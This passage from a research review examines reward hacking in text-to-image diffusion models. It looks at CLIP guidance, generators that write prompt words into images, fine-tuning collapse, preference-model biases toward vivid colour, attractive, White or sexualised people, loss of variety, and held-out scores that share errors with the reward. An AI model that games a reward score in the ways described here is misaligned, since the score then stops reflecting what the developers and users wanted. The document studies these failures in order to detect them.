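The gaps imply that classifier-free guidance would win about 71% of comparisons with CLIP guidance on realism and 62% on the match with the caption. The CLIP score ranked the two methods in the wrong order even on the match with the caption, which it is supposed to measure. This happened even though the guiding network was a large CLIP trained on noised images and the evaluating network was a separate, smaller public version. The two must therefore have shared some weaknesses.

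CLIP guidance still improved on no guidance. It would win 69% of comparisons between the two on caption match and 52% on realism, so this was not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' strict sense. Nichol and colleagues had chosen the strength of each method by human ratings, so people compared CLIP guidance at its best rather than the pictures with the highest CLIP scores.

A year later, *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reported human ratings that were more favourable to CLIP. The system leaves the weights of VQGAN, an older image generator, unchanged and searches for the internal code whose decoded picture best matches the prompt according to CLIP. People rated how well the pictures matched their prompts from 1 to 5, giving VQGAN-CLIP an average of 4.6, GLIDE with CLIP guidance 3.3, and GLIDE with classifier-free guidance 2.3.

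The two GLIDE versions ranked in the opposite order to the one Nichol and colleagues found, but the tests differed in several ways. OpenAI had not released the full GLIDE, so Crowson and colleagues used much smaller public versions. They wrote the 12 prompts themselves, and many asked for an artistic style, as in a charcoal drawing of a cathedral. They also told the raters to rank a poor picture that matched the prompt above a good one that did not, which suits a method that optimises the match. But they gave the competing systems an advantage by showing the best of five pictures from each, against a single attempt from VQGAN-CLIP.

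Despite those limits, the ratings show that people can like images made by maximising similarity. Because an unconstrained search tended to produce pictures that lacked structure, Crowson and colleagues averaged the score over many altered crops of each image and penalised large values in VQGAN's code. The decoder also constrained the search, since it had learned to produce images rather than arbitrary pixels.

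### Written words as a shortcut

Including words from the prompt in an image can also raise its similarity score. Captions on the web often repeat text visible in the image, so recognising that text helps a network match images to captions. When the score is used as a reward, an image generator can therefore get some of the reward for drawing a dog by writing the word "dog" instead.

In *TikZero*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in scientific diagrams. They compared systems that turn a caption into a drawing program and scored the resulting figures with a CLIPScore based on SigLIP. They then replaced every letter in the visible text with the one 13 places along in the alphabet and scored the figures again. This made the words unreadable without changing the drawings.

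| Source of the figures | Score with original text | Score with scrambled text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 51% |
| TikZero | 10.1 | 7.2 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 42% |

Before scrambling, AutomaTikZ v2, which receives the caption directly as text, led TikZero by more than five points. Scrambling removed most of that lead. People who judged how well the figures matched their captions saw only a slight difference between the two systems (−0.18 against −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1).

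Some of the lost score had been deserved, since a circuit diagram should have labels. Even figures made by human authors kept only 50.8% of their score after scrambling. GPT-4o kept less, and Belouadi and colleagues suggest that it may copy too much of the caption. Text is also much more common in diagrams than in the pictures that most prompts ask for.

None of these systems had trained on CLIPScore, so the measurements concern scoring rather than training. Black and colleagues found a related shortcut in a generator fine-tuned with a different kind of reward. They used DDPO and a vision-language model to reward pictures of a given number of animals, and the generator learned to write text that loosely resembled the number. No similar behaviour is reported for the CLIP-reward runs described below. A generator that spells badly may gain little from writing, so the shortcut could earn more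 reward as generators get better at rendering text.

### Fine-tuning on a similarity score

Ba and colleagues report the worst result with CLIP as a reward. They used DRaFT to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which needs only a few denoising steps, separately on several rewards, and they label the CLIP run a crash. The average aesthetic score fell from 6.293 to 5.175, and the GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. The generator's accuracy in drawing requested objects fell from 99% to 38% for one object and from 87% to 4% for two.

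The run damaged the match between image and prompt, which CLIP is supposed to measure. If CLIP's only fault were that it didn't measure beauty, the pictures would have become ugly or plain but still shown the right things. The theory that similarity penalises detail doesn't predict this result either, since a plain picture of one dog should pass GenEval easily.

This may not have been reward hacking. Ba and colleagues attribute the poor results to training collapse but don't report the collapsed generator's CLIP score. If that score rose, the generator was probably producing images like those that an unconstrained search over pixels finds. If it fell, the training broke down, perhaps because a learning rate that suited the other rewards was too high for CLIP.

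In the other runs, which used the same generator and method, the GenEval score was 0.66 after training on PickScore, 0.69 on HPSv2, 0.70 on ImageReward and 0.71 on Ba and colleagues' own ICT score. ICT is CLIP with further training, and it also compares an image vector with a text vector. PickScore and HPSv2 use cosine similarity too, so neither that formula nor DRaFT is enough to cause a collapse.

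Milder changes in the images can be hard to attribute to the similarity reward. In another experiment by Black and colleagues, DDPO rewarded the generator when a vision-language model's description of each picture resembled the prompt. Pictures of animals riding bicycles or washing dishes became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify that style. Black and colleagues suggested that this happened because such scenes are more often drawn than photographed, or because simple pictures are easier for the describing model to recognise. The same could happen with CLIPScore. In Xue and colleagues' runs on CLIP, however, DDPO raised the score far less than ReFL did, so DDPO may often stop well short of the most extreme images.

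Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that over-optimisation was especially noticeable when they fine-tuned a generator on a reward that agreed poorly with human judgments. CLIP and BLIP-2 did worse than the preference models on their TIA2 benchmark, so optimising for either similarity score is probably riskier, though the small size of the CLIP model they tested may explain some of the benchmark difference.

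### A very high score without obvious damage

In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised CLIPScore much further than any of these fine-tuning runs is known to have done, apparently without ruining the pictures. Their method, DTO, improves one picture at a time without changing the generator's weights. It generates a picture normally and records the starting noise and the network's noise prediction at every step. It then changes these recorded values in the direction that raises the reward.

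After each change, DTO runs through the steps again and pulls the adjusted predictions back towards the network's own:

prediction used = network's prediction + w · (adjusted prediction − network's prediction).

In the first half of denoising, w rises from 0 to about 0.5, so the network still largely determines the composition. In the second half, w is 1 and there is no pull. DTO makes ten such changes and keeps the version with the highest reward.

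The table shows results on 400 prompts with CLIPScore (here the cosine multiplied by 100) as the reward. "Best of 10" means generating ten pictures and keeping the one with the highest CLIPScore.

| Generator and method | CLIPScore | VQAScore | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.46 | 83.94 | 29.71 | 22.33 | 1.105 |
| with best of 10 | 32.04 | 87.35 | 30.05 | 22.49 | 1.216 |
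| with DTO | 45.62 | 88.60 | 29.66 | 22.32 | 1.128 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 23.48 | 20.72 | 0.015 |
| with best of 10 | 32.71 | 79.47 | 24.67 | 21.04 | 0.351 |
| with DTO | 44.56 | 83.14 | 24.89 | 20.82 | 0.241 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is not reward hacking, because VQAScore improved and the other scores held up. That is a fair reading of the held-out scores, but most of the rise in CLIPScore still doesn't seem to reflect a better match between image and prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3, picking the best of ten images added 2.6 points to CLIPScore and 3.4 to VQAScore. DTO added another 13.6 points to CLIPScore but only 1.3 to VQAScore. Real photographs and artworks seldom score far above 30 with their own captions, so a better match can hardly explain an average CLIPScore of 45.62. The images probably contain faint patterns that raise CLIPScore but have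 little other effect.

Those patterns seem to raise mainly the score of the particular CLIP that DTO optimised against. PickScore and HPSv2 use the same kind of encoders and the same formula, but their scores did not change with Stable Diffusion 3. In GLIDE, however, guidance also raised the score from a second CLIP.

The held-out scores might also miss some damage. Zhang and colleagues ran DTO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the pull, this time with HPSv2 as the reward. The pictures became noisier, and their FID, a measure of distance from real photographs, rose from 135 to 236. Yet PickScore rose from 20.72 to 23.42, while ImageReward fell slightly, from 0.015 to −0.038. The steady ImageReward in the CLIPScore runs is therefore more reassuring than the steady PickScore. The paper's human ratings come from its main experiments, which used HPSv2, so they don't show how people would judge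 the CLIPScore pictures.

### Pressure, optimiser or base model

Ba and colleagues' generator may have collapsed while DTO's pictures survived because fine-tuning can accumulate more change. DTO makes ten changes to a picture and then starts afresh from the original generator for the next one. Fine-tuning changes weights used for every prompt, and Ba and colleagues drew on 32,000 prompts, so an exploit that raises the score a little can grow from one update to the next. The height of the reward does not explain the difference, since DTO pushed the cosine to about 0.45, while Xue and colleagues' best fine-tuned generator reached 0.42 (a rough comparison, because the two may have used different versions of CLIP).

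Reward gradients alone can't be the reason, since DTO differentiates through CLIP just as DRaFT does. DTO uses the gradient differently, because it keeps pulling back towards the original network's predictions. The other experiments support this. An unconstrained search over pixels produced noise, but altered copies of the image and a smoothness penalty were enough to get recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP, and VQGAN-CLIP did better still with a decoder. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test DTO without this pull when CLIPScore was the reward, so its importance there is inferred from the HPSv2 runs.

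The base model is the hardest factor to judge. Ba and colleagues used a few-step generator, which might be easier to break than the ordinary Stable Diffusion 3 in the DTO experiment. But it survived fine-tuning on four other rewards, and DTO also worked on it with HPSv2. Fragility could therefore explain the failure only in combination with something specific to CLIP, such as the size or direction of its gradients. Fine-tuning the same generator on CLIP at several learning rates, and recording CLIPScore alongside GenEval, would show whether the problem was poor tuning or the reward itself.

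## What happens when predicted preference is maximised

Ba and colleagues' generator collapsed when they trained it on CLIP, but training the same generator on PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward lowered its GenEval score by at most 0.03. Training on a preference model usually degrades a generator more gradually. The generator still makes recognisable pictures, but they drift towards a particular look and leave out more of the prompt's details.

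That look may come from the voters whose choices trained the preference model, if they do like such pictures. It may also come from the training images, since voters can only choose between the pictures they see, or from the backbone, the pretrained network that the developers fine-tuned. Comparing PickScore and HPSv2 helps separate these causes because both started from CLIP ViT-H/14. A bias that only one of them has is unlikely to come from the backbone. If both have a bias that the original CLIP lacks, preference training probably introduced it.

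### One generator, several rewards

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro-1B, a generator with one billion parameters, in separate runs of about 3,000 steps. One run used HPS as the reward, one used an object detector, and one used an alignment model, which is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Another combined HPS with the detector. None used CLIP similarity, so the experiment can't show whether a similarity reward would have done better or worse.

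Each run mainly improved the scores closest to its own reward. Training on HPS over-saturated the colours and lowered the detector and alignment model scores, until the metrics collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on the alignment model produced the same plain, object-centred scenes as training on the detector. Adding the detector to HPS made training steadier, but the colours were still over-saturated.

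Whether HPS training made the generator worse depended on the generator. Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment on Janus-Pro-7B. The table shows results on WISE, where GPT-4o grades pictures for prompts that require general knowledge (for example, a picture of the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should show mooncakes). Consistency with the prompt makes up 70% of the overall score, realism 20% and aesthetics 10%.

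| Reward | 1B, overall | 1B, realism | 7B, overall | 7B, realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.517 |
| Alignment model | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.485 | 0.580 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.481 | 0.516 | 0.570 |

HPS training improved the small model considerably and made the large one slightly worse. If GPT-4o's overall grade is treated as the true reward, the large model's result meets even Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking. Such a small drop in one run would be weak evidence by itself, but on a second benchmark HPS training also raised the small model's total, from 0.911 to 0.931, and lowered the large model's, from 0.981 to 0.956.

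A weak generator probably has more of the faults that HPS can detect. This would also fit Su and colleagues' selection test, in which HPSv2 fell behind CLIP once the generator was stronger.

### Malformed objects

Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning with each of the rewards produced malformed images, with faults such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They tested whether the reward models could detect such faults by collecting 202 pairs of images, each with one well-formed and one malformed picture for the same prompt, and checking which picture scored higher.

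HPS scored the undistorted picture higher in 53% of the pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample of this size. The image-only Aesthetic Score did so in 42%, worse than chance. ImageReward reached 68%, the best result among the eight existing reward models in the test. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, because it still labels a warped racket as a racket.

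The errors can be large. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS scored the well-formed picture 0.280 and the malformed one 0.299. When that gap is multiplied by CLIP's scale of about 100, HPS predicts that 87% of people would choose the malformed picture.

Hong and colleagues describe malformed structure as a loophole that training exploits, but their measurements fit a milder reading, in which the generator already made such mistakes and the rewards did not correct them. Realism on WISE rose under every reward in the 1B runs, which would be odd if training had made deformities much more common. On another benchmark, which measures how faithful pictures are to reality, HPS training lowered the small model's score only from 0.764 to 0.757 and the large model's from 0.869 to 0.854. Scores from ArtifactReward, the researchers' own detector of malformed structure, did not improve meaningfully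 during training under any of the existing rewards.

Voters' preferences are unlikely to have caused this blind spot, since few people want an extra arm and Wu and colleagues had told HPSv2's annotators to mark down badly distorted pictures. The training images may be the cause. HPSv2's pairs mixed pictures from different generators, which often differ so much in finish that a model can predict the choice without using anatomy. ImageReward's pictures came from Stable Diffusion, so structural errors may more often have decided the choice. But ImageReward also has a different backbone, BLIP, so it is unclear whether the images or the backbone explains the difference. Including PickScore in the test would have helped to separate the two explanations.

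### Colour and brightness

Different preference models bias colour in different ways. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report a bias towards reddish tones in HPSv2, purple in PickScore and overexposure in ImageReward. If they are right, HPSv2 and PickScore developed different colour biases from the same starting network.

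Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured brightness and vividness in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, a study of inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked part of an image. They had an inpainting model make 16 versions of each picture, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the inpainting model with DPO to favour the best. GPT-4 then rated the results. With BrushNet as the inpainting model, training on HPSv2's picks gave ratings about 6 points higher for brightness, 8 for composition and 11 for colour than training on PickScore's. With FLUX.1 Fill, the gaps were only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

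Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPSv2 favours bright, complex, vivid pictures and that PickScore favours dim, simple, muted ones. But their ratings compare the two trained versions only with each other, not with the untrained model. They show that PickScore leads to dimmer pictures than HPSv2, which could happen even if PickScore were neutral on brightness.

The training data support the second possibility. GPT-4 also rated 1,000 pairs from each model's dataset. In HPSv2's data, the chosen pictures scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In PickScore's data, the corresponding differences were 0.01, 0.2 and −0.2. Choices that don't depend on brightness should teach a model to ignore brightness, and there is no obvious reason they would teach it to reward dim pictures.

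HPSv2's bias toward vivid colour therefore probably comes from its data. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because PickScore started from the same network and did not acquire it. It is less clear whether the annotators or the images caused the bias. HPSv2's annotators may have liked vivid colour, or the generators with the strongest colours may also have made the best pictures in other respects. Pick-a-Pic's users may have liked vivid colour just as much but seldom saw two pictures that differed in it. To find out, researchers would have to show people pairs that differ only in colour.

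Shen and colleagues suggest the image encoder as another source of the bias, because the gradient reaches the generator through it and not through the text encoder. But the gradient of a cosine score with respect to the pixels also depends on the prompt's vector, even though training the generator leaves that vector unchanged. Wu and colleagues got most of HPSv2's accuracy with the image encoder frozen, so preference training can encode preferences in the prompt vectors alone. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture. The bias evidently depends on both encoders.

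Xue and colleagues saw brighter tones and richer detail as they trained on HPS, but Shen and colleagues say that reward models favour smooth pictures with little detail. They may be describing different kinds of detail, since a picture can be full of ornaments and still have plastic-looking skin. Shen and colleagues attribute the preference for smooth pictures to training images from outdated generators and criteria too coarse to capture fine differences. That is plausible for texture, because a model can't learn to reward realistic skin if neither picture in a pair has it, but they did not test this explanation separately.

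The same bias can help one generator and harm another. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, and training on HPSv2 made them garish. On one benchmark, GPT-4 gave the untrained model 79.4 overall, the HPSv2 version 79.9 and the PickScore version 82.7. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and HPSv2 did slightly better than PickScore with it, at 84.7 against 84.2. When Yuan and colleagues used more training data or more candidates per picture, the HPSv2 versions' scores from other reward models kept rising, but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell.

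### Attractive faces

There is direct evidence about people's taste in faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, analysed how 47 people each ranked sets of four faces. They told the participants that AI had made every picture, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which should be of similar quality, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did this even when the instructions asked about image quality, and more strongly when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference.

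The researchers then edited 100 photographs along 40 attributes, such as age, nose shape and attractiveness, and scored the results against the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 (0.64, 0.68 and 0.52). For ImageReward, it ranked fourth, with a correlation of 0.30. For plain CLIP, attractiveness was not among the top five attributes, and heavy makeup had the strongest correlation, which was negative.

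Optimising such a score can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, a method that raises an image's reward by adjusting the starting noise while leaving the generator's weights unchanged. They asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised HPSv2.1 for 20 steps. With the generator PixArt-α, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and a separate classifier's attractiveness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. Fine-tuning the weights had a similar effect. After they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with prompts from a general preference dataset, the faces it generated on request were more attractive, younger and more female than before.

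Voters' taste is the most likely cause of this bias, and the evidence for it is stronger than for the cause of any other failure in this section. People show the same bias with real photographs, CLIP shows little sign of it, and HPSv3 has it despite using a different backbone. ImageReward's weaker bias also fits this explanation, because its annotators were told to put alignment, fidelity and harmlessness above personal taste. However, its backbone could also explain the difference. The 47 participants were not the voters whose choices trained the models, so the claim that those voters shared the bias is an inference.

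The preference models are in a sense right, because people do tend to choose the more attractive face. But probably few voters saw a prompt that asked for an unattractive one, so the training data contained few examples from which a model could learn when this preference should not apply.

### A newer backbone does not end the problem

HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model instead of CLIP. Ma and colleagues used DanceGRPO to train a generator separately on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, and reported less reward hacking with HPSv3 than with the others.

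A KL penalty can reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 using Flow-GRPO, with the KL penalty set to β = 0.01. One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps, the generator added a person the prompt hadn't mentioned, and the image still received a high HPSv3 score.

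Training with HPSv3 had mixed results on two benchmarks of prompt adherence. On short prompts, it raised the TIIF score from 65.3 to 68.8, with by far the largest gain in rendering text. On UniGenBench++, an extended version of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it lowered the overall score from 61.0 to 58.8 and the score for producing a requested style from 87.6 to 81.2. The same training with PickScore gave 68.3 on TIIF and 61.0 overall on UniGenBench++, so HPSv3, the newer model, was not clearly the better reward.

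Other tests of HPSv3 show a similar weakness with unusual styles. In one example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), the prompt asked for a vintage black-and-white film look, but HPSv3 gave 10.95 to a colour picture and 9.28 to a black-and-white one. A system trained to choose sampling settings that raise HPSv3 developed the same bias. *Position* (2025), a paper on how a single standard of beauty narrows artistic expression, tested photographs with deliberate motion blur or grain. Even when the prompt asked for these effects, HPSv3 scored the photographs well below generated pictures without them.

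HPSv3's failure with black-and-white pictures more likely comes from the annotation instructions than from its backbone. Wu and colleagues told annotators to prioritise an image's appearance over its match with the prompt, and HPSv3's dataset builds on theirs. Chen and colleagues found that generators trained on HPSv2.1, which has a different backbone (CLIP), also ignored requests for black-and-white pictures.

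The added person is harder to explain. Kao and colleagues think that preference models overvalue pictures centred on people, which could be because voters like such pictures or because the better training pictures happened to show people. One picture isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The backbone is again an unlikely cause, since Su and colleagues found that a similar vision-language model without preference training was much better than HPSv3 at telling true descriptions from false ones. Using a similarity score might even have helped avoid this error, if CLIP does give lower scores to pictures with additions that a caption would mention.

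### Loss of variety

A user who dislikes a picture can try again with another random seed, which sets the starting noise. After fine-tuning, the new picture is often nearly the same. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) measured this for a generator trained with Flow-GRPO, using eight seeds for each of 200 prompts. The average distance between pictures for the same prompt, calculated with an image network called DINOv2, fell from 0.36 to 0.24.

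Part of such a fall could be harmless, because pictures can be wrong in many ways and a generator that makes fewer mistakes will also produce less variety. But when the researchers compared only correct pictures, the distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24 on the 127 prompts for which both versions had at least three correct pictures. On relations between objects, having fewer mistakes explained more of the loss, though only seven prompts qualified. The study concerns skills such as counting and placing objects, so it is better evidence about this kind of training than about preference models in particular.

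*DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes nearly identical characters and camera angles to a reward that scores each picture alone. Such a reward gives the generator no higher score for making its second picture different from its first. Jena and colleagues prove the same point for any reward, even a perfect one. The objective is therefore the main cause of similar pictures across seeds, which can occur even without flaws in the voters' choices, the training images or the backbone. The evidence is firm that the objective reduces variety, but the proof doesn't establish how much variety a real training run will lose.

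Chen and colleagues measured a different loss, which the objective alone can't explain. They wrote 3,200 prompts that specify different kinds of faces, art styles, layouts and lighting, and tested FLUX.1-dev on them before and after training on HPSv2.1.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | Range of styles (higher is more varied) | Likeness of faces (lower is more varied) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
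| None | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.280 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.348 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.391 | 0.517 |

The faces became nearly identical even though the prompts described different people, and the pictures stayed bright even when a prompt asked for dark, "low key" lighting. A generator that maximised a perfect reward would make a single picture for each prompt, but the picture for a low-key prompt would be dark. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute these results to biases in the reward model. Yuan and colleagues found a preference for bright pictures in HPSv2's data, which could explain the lighting, and voters' liking for attractive faces could explain some of the likeness between faces. These links are plausible, but no experiment has traced them through a training run.

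The GenEval score also fell by about 0.14, much more than in Ba and colleagues' runs on preference models. Those runs used a different generator and method, so the larger drop may be due to harder training or a more vulnerable generator.

### Sexualised women and fewer non-White people

The loss of variety also affects who appears in the pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues at Princeton and Harvard used ReNO with three fast generators and several rewards. As a control, they included a reward that only increases fine detail and involves no training data. Because ReNO doesn't change the generator's weights, the results show which way each reward pushes a picture, but not how far fine-tuning would move a generator in that direction.

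The prompts in the first experiment described people in ordinary situations, such as a Black woman holding a cellphone. Optimising PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. It also increased the amount of bare skin, again more for women. No other reward had as large an effect.

In the second experiment, prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" named an occupation but not race or gender. The researchers chose starting noise that produced an Asian, Black or Latino person and then optimised the reward. The table shows how often the person appeared White afterwards, averaged over the three groups.

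| Reward | Share that turned White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| Fine detail only (control) | 20% |

HPS made almost everyone in the pictures White, while PickScore was hardly different from the control. PickScore strongly sexualised the pictures, so its influence was not just weaker overall. Both models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which suggests that each bias comes mainly from the training data. CLIP's figure is above the control's, so the backbone may also contribute.

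The exact figures may be unreliable for two reasons. First, Abdel Magid and colleagues identified race with a CLIP image encoder, so a CLIP-based reward could have changed the classifier's output more than the person's appearance. That can't easily explain PickScore's low figure or ImageReward's result, since ImageReward uses BLIP. Second, the strength of the optimisation may have differed between rewards.

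The data could have caused the shift towards White faces. HPSv2 and ImageReward both took prompts from DiffusionDB and relied on hired annotators, while PickScore learned from people choosing pictures for themselves. The annotators may have preferred White faces, or the generators may have drawn them better. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnicity biases in human preference datasets and examined how reward models trained on them inherit these biases. Its findings support the data as a cause but do not separate the annotators' preferences from differences in image quality.

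The sexualisation most likely comes from the users of PickScore's web app, who chose images anonymously and for their own purposes, whereas ImageReward's annotators had to rate harmlessness. The images in the dataset also matter. An earlier audit that Abdel Magid and colleagues cite found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, so the dataset contained sexual pictures. This attribution is only moderately firm, because no one has retrained PickScore without such pictures to see whether the effect disappears.

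Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. The reward models tended to give women higher scores for jobs that mostly women do in the United States, and men higher scores for jobs that mostly men do. These stereotypes probably come from the pictures and captions used to pretrain the backbones, since the models tested included CLIP and VQAScore, which have no training on human preferences.

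## How reward hacking is detected

Researchers usually check for reward hacking by fine-tuning a generator on one score and tracking several others. Hong and colleagues, for example, trained on HPS and tracked the score from an object detector. The main weakness of this check is that the held-out scores may have the same errors as the reward.

### Scores that share their errors

Let q be the quality of an image by the developer's own standard, s an error that the reward and the held-out score share, and a and b the errors peculiar to each:

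reward = q + s + a

held-out score = q + s + b

Suppose training lowers image quality q by 0.1, raises the error s that the reward and the held-out score share by 0.4, raises the reward's separate error a by 0.7, and leaves the held-out score's separate error b unchanged. The reward (q + s + a) rises by 1.0 and the held-out score (q + s + b) rises by 0.3, although the image is worse. Averaging many held-out scores tends to cancel their separate errors, but it does not reduce the shared error s.

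CLIP is an obvious source of shared error. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 all use CLIP encoders, and the common aesthetic predictor is a small network that turns CLIP's image vector into a rating. If a malformed hand barely changes the output of CLIP's image encoder, all four scores may fail to reflect the flaw. This seems to have happened in Zhang and colleagues' unrestrained HPSv2 run, where PickScore rose along with the reward while the pictures became noisier.

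Scores that share a backbone don't always move together. When the same researchers raised CLIPScore by 16 points on Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore did not change. A score with a different backbone isn't necessarily independent, either. ImageReward uses BLIP, but its training data resemble HPSv2's, so it could have learned some of the same preferences.

Researchers often justify a score by showing that it ranks generators as people do. On 11 generators, Ma and colleagues found rank correlations with human judgment of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.30 for CLIP. Those generators ranged from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX, so the test mostly shows whether a score separates strong generators from weak ones. Detecting reward hacking means comparing a generator with a version of itself trained hard on a related score, which is probably harder.

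### The SRPO human study

Shen and colleagues made that comparison with human raters to test SRPO, their fine-tuning method, which rewards the difference between an image's scores for a desired and an undesired description. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev in several ways, always with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. They then generated images for 500 prompts, 125 each from the animation, concept art, painting and photo categories of a standard set. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part, and five annotators judged the images for each prompt. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of images rated excellent. Direct-Align is SRPO's training procedure with the ordinary HPS reward.

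| Method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
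| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

A developer who chose by HPS would have picked ReFL, which people rated lowest, and would have seen no difference between SRPO and the original. Checking the usual held-out scores would not have corrected the mistake. ReFL, DRaFT, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align all lowered the share of excellent images, yet all four raised PickScore and ImageReward. Because ImageReward also rose, CLIP can't be the only source of the shared error. GenEval fell for all four, but it also fell for SRPO, by about as much as for Direct-Align.

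The drop in human ratings is less certain than it looks in the table. With one image per prompt, five annotators would give 2,500 ratings for each method. If all of these were independent, DRaFT's drop of 0.6 points would be about one standard error and ReFL's drop of 2.2 points would be nearly four. But ratings of the same image are not independent, and treating each of the 500 images as a single observation reduces ReFL's drop to 1.7 standard errors. The study is therefore fairly clear evidence that a higher HPS brought no visible improvement, but weaker evidence that it made the images worse.

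SRPO's lead is too large to be chance, but the rating rules favoured it. Annotators lowered an image's realism rating by one level for each fault, such as an oily surface, over-saturated colour or overly simple texture, and SRPO was designed to remove these faults. An image was rated excellent overall only if it was excellent on every dimension, so a lapse in realism disqualified it. Yet three quarters of the prompts came from the animation, concept art and painting categories, where a user may not want realism. The annotators also judged several criteria by comparing images with each other, so SRPO's images may have lowered the ratings of the rest. In addition, Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT. These problems affect the comparison between the original FLUX and the HPS-trained versions less, because those all went through the same procedure.

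In a smaller test, Shen and colleagues asked people about reward hacking directly. For each of 200 prompts, annotators saw three pictures, one each from versions of the model trained with PickScore on the early denoising steps, the late steps or all of them. They looked for too much saturation, too much smoothness or a lack of detail, and marked the worst picture as hacked. The version trained on the late steps got significantly more marks. This ranks the versions but doesn't measure how common reward hacking was, because three equally good versions would each have received about a third of the marks.

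### When two judges disagree

A vision-language model can serve as a held-out judge with a different backbone and no training on the usual preference datasets. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, from July 2026, used Gemini 3 Flash this way. The study left the generators' weights unchanged and trained a language model to choose sampling settings for each prompt: the prompt's wording, a negative prompt describing what to avoid, the guidance strength and the noise schedule. Gemini compared each picture with one made with the default settings, on both prompt adherence and aesthetics. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as a tie.

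The table gives win rates against the default settings, in percent, after training on HPSv3 and after training on Gemini's judgments.

| Generator and setting | Trained on HPSv3: HPSv3 | Trained on HPSv3: Gemini | Trained on Gemini: HPSv3 | Trained on Gemini: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, prompt | 65.4 | 37.7 | 52.1 | 60.1 |
| SD 3.5, negative prompt | 73.8 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 56.5 |
| SD 3.5, guidance | 63.3 | 42.3 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
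| SD 3.5, noise schedule | 47.9 | 52.7 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| FLUX, prompt | 67.5 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| FLUX, negative prompt | 42.5 | 65.8 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
| FLUX, guidance | 65.0 | 47.4 | 58.8 | 48.9 |
| FLUX, noise schedule | 65.8 | 57.9 | 51.3 | 51.0 |

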